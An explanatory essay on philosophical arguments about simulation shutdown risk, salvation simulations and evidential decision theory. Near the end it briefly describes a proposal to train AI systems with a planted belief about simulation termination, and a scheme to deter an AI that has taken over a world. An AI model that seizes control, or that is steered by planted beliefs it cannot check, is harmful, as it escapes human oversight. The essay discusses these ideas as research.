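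Saad's claim holds if the risk of shutdown is constant, but uncertainty about whether we are simulated makes that risk decline over time. Shutdown can then reduce the expected value of the far future by at most a fraction equal to the probability that we are simulated, here a fifth. Even for someone 90% sure of being simulated, at least a tenth of that value would remain, which would still far outweigh the present if the far future matters millions of times more.

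In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) gives a separate argument that could reduce the relative importance of improving the far future much further. Short simulations take less computing power than long ones, so advanced civilisations may run many that cover only a period like ours. Many copies of you would then be making the same choices as you. If you help someone today, your copies do so too, and their help counts in every simulation that lasts long enough. If you try to improve the far future, only your unsimulated copies can succeed, because the simulated ones have no far future to improve.

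Tomasik estimates how many times more good we do by aiming at the far future than by helping now as

T × D ÷ (E/N + F).

E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term, and N is the amount that an average civilisation's future computers will produce. F is the share of that future experience that occurs in detailed simulations of planets at roughly our stage. T adjusts for future experiences being more intense and easier to control, and D adjusts for the difficulty of influencing them from here. Tomasik sets T at 10,000, D at one thousandth and F at one millionth, and suggests that E/N may be below 10⁻³⁰. On these values, the far future is about ten million times more important than the near term. If there were no simulations of planets like ours, F would be zero and the far future would be at least 10³¹ times more important.

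So the argument makes the far future's advantage far smaller but doesn't remove it. Tomasik says that other inputs could favour helping now, but a higher F alone would not be enough. F is a fraction and cannot exceed 1, so with his values for T and D, the far future's advantage is still at least about ten to one. To favour helping now, one would also have to think that future experiences are less intense or harder to influence than he assumes.

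Unlike Saad's argument, Tomasik's keeps most of its force even if we are probably not simulated. A 20% chance that such simulations are common would raise his figure of ten million only to about fifty million, because we would have so many copies if the simulations were common. This depends on counting what all the copies do. Someone who counts only the results of their own act can reply that they are 80% likely to be unsimulated, so the far future keeps most of its advantage. Tomasik concedes that this reply might work for people who identify with only one of their copies.

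### Shutdown as an escape from something worse

Saad also considers whether shutdown could be the better outcome. He observes that every possible future has a last generation whose lives and projects are cut short. From an impartial point of view, he sees no reason why this would be worse if it happened to us than to a later, perhaps larger generation. That is true, but an early end would also prevent all the lives in between, and anyone who thinks that good lives make the world better will count this as an immense loss.

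The argument is stronger if the future will contain more bad than good. We might create digital minds whose suffering no benefit could outweigh, or send out probes that spread simple life across the galaxy, where evolution would produce suffering as it has on Earth. Shutdown could then be less bad than continuing. Saad adds that trying to cause a shutdown might be worthwhile even if we were probably not simulated and the attempt would probably fail.

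Some theories of value support shutdown even if the future would contain more good than bad. One kind gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On another, each further good adds less value than the one before, while each further bad counts in full. If we are simulated, the wider world probably already contains vast amounts of good, so on this second theory any good we add would count for little against the suffering we add. Saad reasons that if we are not simulated, trying to trigger a shutdown would fail and do little harm.

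These premises are all disputed. Diminishing value is appealing partly because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Saad notes that some philosophers doubt that a good theory has to avoid it. The claim that a failed attempt would do little harm also looks wrong, given his own list of triggers. For example, provoking the simulators' moral objections would mean causing terrible suffering, and the victims would suffer whether or not simulators existed.

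Saad warns that acting too soon could be a grave moral error, even if the evidence favoured shutdown. He compares the situation to being on a slowly leaking ship. Jumping overboard with a life vest may be the best option so far, but someone may yet fix the leak or find a lifeboat. He also cites the unilateralist's curse. If many well-meaning people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, and in this case the mistake would kill everyone else too. Both warnings count heavily against trying to cause a shutdown, since it would be irreversible and waiting would usually keep the option open.

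### Clues about the risk and the simulators

Saad argues that the Fermi paradox should raise our estimate of shutdown risk. The paradox is that we see no sign of other civilisations, although the universe seems to have countless places where they could arise. If the universe were full of advanced civilisations and a shutdown were easy to trigger, one of them would probably have triggered it already, so our survival would be reassuring. We lack that reassurance if there are no other civilisations. Their absence is not direct evidence of danger, though, and the simulators may have simulated only one inhabited planet to save resources.

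According to the doomsday argument, our place in the order of births is evidence that humanity may end soon. If one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, another holds balls numbered 1 to a million, and you draw number 7 from one of them, the ball is 100,000 times more likely to have come from the urn with ten. Similarly, you are much more likely to be roughly the 60-billionth human if 100 billion people will ever live than if a billion billion will. How much the argument raises the probability of early extinction depends on what you believed beforehand and on whom you count as an observer like you.

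The simulation argument and the doomsday argument weaken each other. If humanity ends early, we are less likely to create the many simulated people that the simulation argument requires. And if there are many simulations, we might have a typical place among all observers even if we come very early in the history of our own universe. Saad notes that one can still apply the doomsday argument to our universe alone. Turchin and colleagues do so and conclude that we are probably in a simulation that will end soon. Both arguments rely on spreading credence evenly over observers, so anyone who rejects that principle, as Schwarz does, need not accept this conclusion.

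We also can't assume that a simulator would be kind. The simulation argument gives us reason to think that someone made our universe, but not that they are perfectly good, and the amount of suffering here suggests that they may be flawed or indifferent. Saad takes this as some support for dangers usually associated with religion, such as a creator who intervenes catastrophically or imposes a terrible afterlife. But simulation could also help defend belief in God, since God might have made a good world in which some free person chose to simulate ours. Saad leaves the overall effect on religious risks open. *Our Reality*, an essay on who might be simulating us, suggests an AI that cares only about making paperclips and runs the simulation to learn what kinds of superintelligence evolved species tend to build.

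A simulator like that might end our world if we gave up on superintelligence, whereas one afraid of an escape might end it if we went ahead. The other triggers conflict in the same way. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* appeals to the simulators directly, which is sensible if they can be persuaded but reckless if they dislike being noticed. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes using such ignorance to make AI systems cautious. It would train them to believe that harming humanity could get the simulation terminated and that nobody inside can tell how much harm is too much, so that they avoid all harm. But this works only because the proposal also stipulates that the simulators value humanity. Without some such assumption, we cannot tell which acts are cautious. Even limiting our computation, the precaution that depends least on what the simulators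 want, could be a mistake if they are waiting to see what we would simulate.

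## The case for running good simulations as evidence about our own world

Saad proposes treating our own choices as evidence of what the simulators have already done, which doesn't require guessing what would please or provoke them. If we decide to run simulations whose inhabitants are safe, that is evidence that similar civilisations make the same decision. And if civilisations like ours run many such simulations, we are more likely to be in one. Saad calls acts chosen for this reason non-causal interventions.

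In a salvation simulation, minds like ours are immune to catastrophe but have plenty of misleading evidence that they are in danger. In a doom simulation, they will suffer a catastrophe whatever they do. Evidence that civilisations like ours will mass-produce salvation simulations is therefore good news about our own prospects, while similar evidence about doom simulations is bad news. We could produce some good news long before salvation simulations are feasible, for instance by setting up a fund to sponsor them later.

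Suppose that the ten civilisations in the earlier example, one unsimulated and nine simulated, are of equal size and all face ordinary risks. None of them is a salvation simulation, so your chance of being in one is zero. If the unsimulated civilisation also runs ninety salvation simulations, ninety of the hundred civilisations are safe, and the indifference principle puts your chance of being safe at 90%.

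Your decision is evidence about whether you live in a dangerous world or a safe one, but it doesn't change which one you live in. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, makes the same distinction with a barometer, whose fall indicates rain without causing it. He imagines a world government in 2100 that expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each 90% likely on the astronomical evidence. The government resolves that if a burst occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live. By the reasoning of the doomsday argument, people alive in 2100 would then be improbably early in human history if a burst occurred, so they should expect that none will. Bostrom holds that adopting the plan would give the government reason to expect no bursts, but would have no effect on whether they occur.

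### Good news and good results

Whether to seek good news of this kind depends on how one should make decisions. Saad uses voting as an example. Suppose you know that your vote won't change the result and that you could do more good with the time. You also know that people who think like you will vote for the better candidate if and only if you do, and that she will probably win if and only if they vote for her. Evidential decision theory recommends voting, because your vote is a sign that she will win, while causal decision theory recommends staying at home.

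The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking it alone, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer. In a survey of professional philosophers that Saad cites, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes, the usual answer in causal decision theory, and 31.2% favoured taking only the closed box, the usual answer in evidential decision theory. Saad notes that some philosophers doubt whether the two theories divide this way.

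Both theories multiply the value V of each possible outcome O by a probability and add up the results. They use different probabilities for an act A:

Evidential expected value of A = Σ P(O given A) × V(O)

Causal expected value of A = Σ P(if I did A, O would occur) × V(O)

Founding the salvation fund raises the first probability of our being safe but doesn't change the second. A follower of causal decision theory would therefore not expect the fund to protect us, and would spend the money on any better use available.

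### The evidentialist's wager

Saad thinks that even people who favour causal decision theory may have reason to support salvation simulations. He relies on an argument from *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021). Since experts disagree about decision theory, nobody should be certain that the causal theory is right. One way to handle this uncertainty is to multiply the expected value each theory assigns to an act by your credence in that theory, then add the results.

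Suppose you have 90% credence in causal theory and 10% in evidential theory. Supporting salvation simulations loses 1 unit of value under either theory and gains 100 units under evidential theory alone. The act is therefore worth −1 under causal theory and 99 under evidential theory. The weighted total is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 99, or +9, which favors supporting the simulations. The total stays positive as long as your credence in evidential theory is above 1%.

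The evidential benefit can be large because other people may be deciding as you do. MacAskill and colleagues replace the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure, one in the open box and possibly ten in the closed one. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box is better by 8.8 expected lives on evidential theory and worse by one life on causal theory. Someone with only 1% credence in evidential theory would still take both boxes. But if 1,025 other people face the same choice, and your taking only the closed box is evidence that makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same, the extra lives they would save are enough to change that decision. These people don't count on causal theory, because your choice has no effect on theirs.

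The calculation assumes that we can measure the two theories' values on one scale. This is notoriously hard for moral theories, which disagree about what is valuable. MacAskill and colleagues reply that causal and evidential decision theory disagree only about which probabilities to use, so an altruist can apply the same values to both. This seems right for anyone with a settled view of which outcomes are good.

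It is harder to say whether we should follow a theory merely because it assigns higher stakes to the choice. In support of hedging, MacAskill and colleagues describe a Newcomb problem in which the closed box may hold a million doses of the cure and the open one holds a stick of gum. Leaving the gum seems sensible even if you lean towards causal theory. They also reverse the stakes, so that a million lives are at stake according to causal theory and only some gum according to evidential theory. Taking both boxes then seems sensible. In their study, people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher according to evidential theory.

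MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which evidential theory loses, which shows that their common scale isn't rigged in its favour. In this case, an evil twin makes the same choice as you but gives the proceeds to a charity that undoes your charity's work, dollar for dollar. His sums are half the size of yours, so his choice cancels half of what evidential theory says you would gain. Evidential theory then has $4,800 at stake, against $10,000 for causal theory. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, though. If the universe is infinite, their favoured way of comparing infinite worlds lets evidential theory win whenever your credence in it is above zero. That should worry anyone who distrusts arguments in which a tiny probability of enormous stakes settles everything.

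They also concede that it is an open question whether we should hedge at all. If we are unsure which decision theory is right, we should also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty, then how to settle that question, and so on without end. Some philosophers would follow the theory they find most credible, but Saad objects that this lets a small difference in credence outweigh any difference in stakes. Others would allow for risk aversion, or treat the theories as members of a parliament who bargain with one another. Saad expects most methods sensitive to stakes would still favour salvation simulations, though he says philosophers have barely explored these methods.

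### Are our choices evidence about the simulators?

The wager works only if your choice is evidence about the choices of many other agents. One objection is that some agents might tend to do the opposite of what you do. MacAskill and colleagues answer that you should expect more agents to resemble you than to oppose you, unless you have some reason to think you are unusual. An exact balance between the two groups would be a strange coincidence, and if more agents did the opposite, evidential decision theory would recommend the other act.

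This answer is more convincing for Newcomb's problem than for salvation simulations. Civilisations able to simulate billions of minds would make the relevant decisions, and their motives and advisers may be quite unlike ours. A fund set up by a few philanthropists today is weak evidence about what such civilisations choose. Suppose you think it 10% likely that civilisations like ours run the ninety salvation simulations in the example, and the fund raises your estimate to 11%. Your chance of being in one rises from 9% to 9.9%. That increase could still justify spending a modest sum if the catastrophe were bad enough, but the gain is far smaller than the jump from zero to 90% suggests.

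### Who would be safer?

A more serious difficulty is that adding salvation simulations doesn't rescue anybody. In the example, the same ten civilisations are in danger before and after the ninety safe ones are added. Each inhabitant can be more confident of being safe, although just as many catastrophes will happen. Someone who cares only about their own civilisation may still welcome the added confidence, but the wager is addressed to altruists, and an altruist who wants fewer catastrophes gains nothing. The ninety extra civilisations might contain many good lives, but creating good lives is a different aim from reducing risk, and people who doubt its importance need not support it.

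Replacing dangerous simulations with safe ones would be much better. If the unsimulated civilisation turned its nine ordinary simulations into salvation simulations, your chance of being safe would again be 90%, and only one civilisation would remain in danger. The proposal is therefore strongest as advice about which simulations to run in place of worse ones. Saad warns against forgetting the larger world that would contain our universe if it were simulated.

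Confidence in being safe could also make people careless. If everyone in the hundred civilisations relaxed because they were 90% sure of it, the ten in real danger would relax too. An altruist should keep working against nuclear war and pandemics, since the work matters most in the worlds where the danger is real.

Saad also argues that salvation simulations can do little about catastrophes that would strike, if at all, before anyone could build such simulations. Suppose there is one unsimulated civilisation, with a 50% chance of dying out that early. It can run simulations only if it survives, and by then the danger has passed. Committing to run any number of them therefore leaves the chance of early extinction at 50%. Saad concludes that overlooking this limit would waste resources.

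That reasoning works for a lone civilisation but seems too strict if there are many. Suppose 100 unsimulated civilisations face the same danger, and the 50 that survive run 90 salvation simulations each. Of the 4,600 civilisations that pass through our stage of history, only 50 are doomed. The chance of being in one of them is about 1%, compared with 50% if the survivors had run no simulations. If a commitment made now is evidence of what survivors elsewhere do, it could be good news even about early dangers, although the 50 doomed civilisations would still die out.

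### Simulations that would be bad news

The argument for running good simulations also counts against running some useful ones. If researchers simulated conscious people facing nuclear war, they would make it more likely that we are in such a simulation and will succumb. Saad suggests using only unconscious simulations for this research. Researchers could instead run enough harmless simulations to outnumber the catastrophic ones, but he considers that morally objectionable, presumably because people would still suffer in the catastrophic ones. Simulating conscious people with short lives would likewise lower our own life expectancy, and simulating short-lived civilisations would lower our civilisation's. Followers of evidential theory therefore have a selfish reason to avoid simulations that are already wrong because they harm their inhabitants.

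Salvation simulations raise an ethical problem of their own, because they have to deceive the people in them. If the inhabitants knew they were safe, they would not be in our position, and we could infer nothing about our own chances from their numbers. They would have to fear wars and pandemics that could never destroy them, and some would spend their careers trying to prevent such disasters. With ten billion people in each, the ninety simulations in the example would deceive 900 billion people. Like the tests on Emma in Bradley and Saad's example, creating conscious people in order to mislead them looks like mistreatment, even if their lives are good overall.

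Inhabitants protected from catastrophe would still suffer ordinary illness and grief. Saad mentions simulations that compensate people in an afterlife, and others in which most of those who appear to suffer feel nothing. Compensation might make a life worth living without excusing the deception. Running the second kind of simulation could backfire, because it would be evidence that many people around us who appear to suffer feel nothing, and we might then care less about helping them.

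### Lowering the odds that we are simulated

Other non-causal interventions are meant to make it less likely that we are simulated, which would also reduce the risk of shutdown. Saad describes "totem" simulations, whose inhabitants can easily test whether they are simulated. If most simulated people had such a test and we did not, we would probably be unsimulated. Keeping all simulated people unconscious would have a similar effect, since we are conscious. Simulators could also prevent simulated people from creating conscious simulations of their own, which would limit the number of simulated minds like ours.

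These measures work against the original proposal. Adding ninety salvation simulations to the example raises the chance that we are simulated from 90% to 99%, which increases our risk of being shut down unless the simulators also protect us from that. Totem simulations let their inhabitants know they are simulated, which salvation simulations have to hide. Someone persuaded by Saad's reasoning would have to decide whether it is better to be safe inside a simulation or to be outside one.

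Saad extends the method to philosophical questions. For example, if free will is less likely in a deterministic world, running deterministic simulations of people like us might lower the probability that we have it. He admits that the idea is "weird and wacky", but says we should expect odd results when applying decision theory under uncertainty about who and where we are, and he asks critics to identify the mistake. Oddity alone doesn't show that the argument is wrong. But the free-will example shows that such an intervention may accomplish little, because it would leave everyone who already exists as free as before.

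### Earlier and later versions

In 2023 Saad knew of no published work on reducing catastrophic risks in this way. When he sent a research proposal on it to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing extreme suffering, he learned that people there had already considered the idea. The center lists the paper by MacAskill and colleagues among its research. Saad planned to expand his version into a stand-alone paper, but as of June 2026 his publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, did not include one. In *Research by Theme*, a list of his work, he refers readers to the 2023 report for his treatment of simulations and reasoning about one's place in the world.

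In *Back to the Future*, Turchin makes a related but more extravagant proposal for rescuing people whom a malevolent AI is torturing in some unreachable part of reality. A benevolent AI would create a thousand copies of the victim's next moment of experience, in which the pain has begun to ease. The victim should then be almost certain of being one of the rescued copies. This works only if a copy is the same person as the original without any causal connection between them, an assumption Saad's proposal doesn't need. It also has the same weakness as adding salvation simulations, because the malevolent AI goes on torturing its victim.

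The forum post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes using simulations to influence how a hostile AI behaves. Civilisations that survive the arrival of advanced AI would simulate young species building it, and reward simulated AIs that behave well. A hostile AI that had taken over a real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations, and might spare the inhabitants in the hope of a reward. Unlike a salvation simulation, this could save people who were really in danger. It could also appeal to causal decision theorists, since reading about the plan might cause an AI to behave differently.
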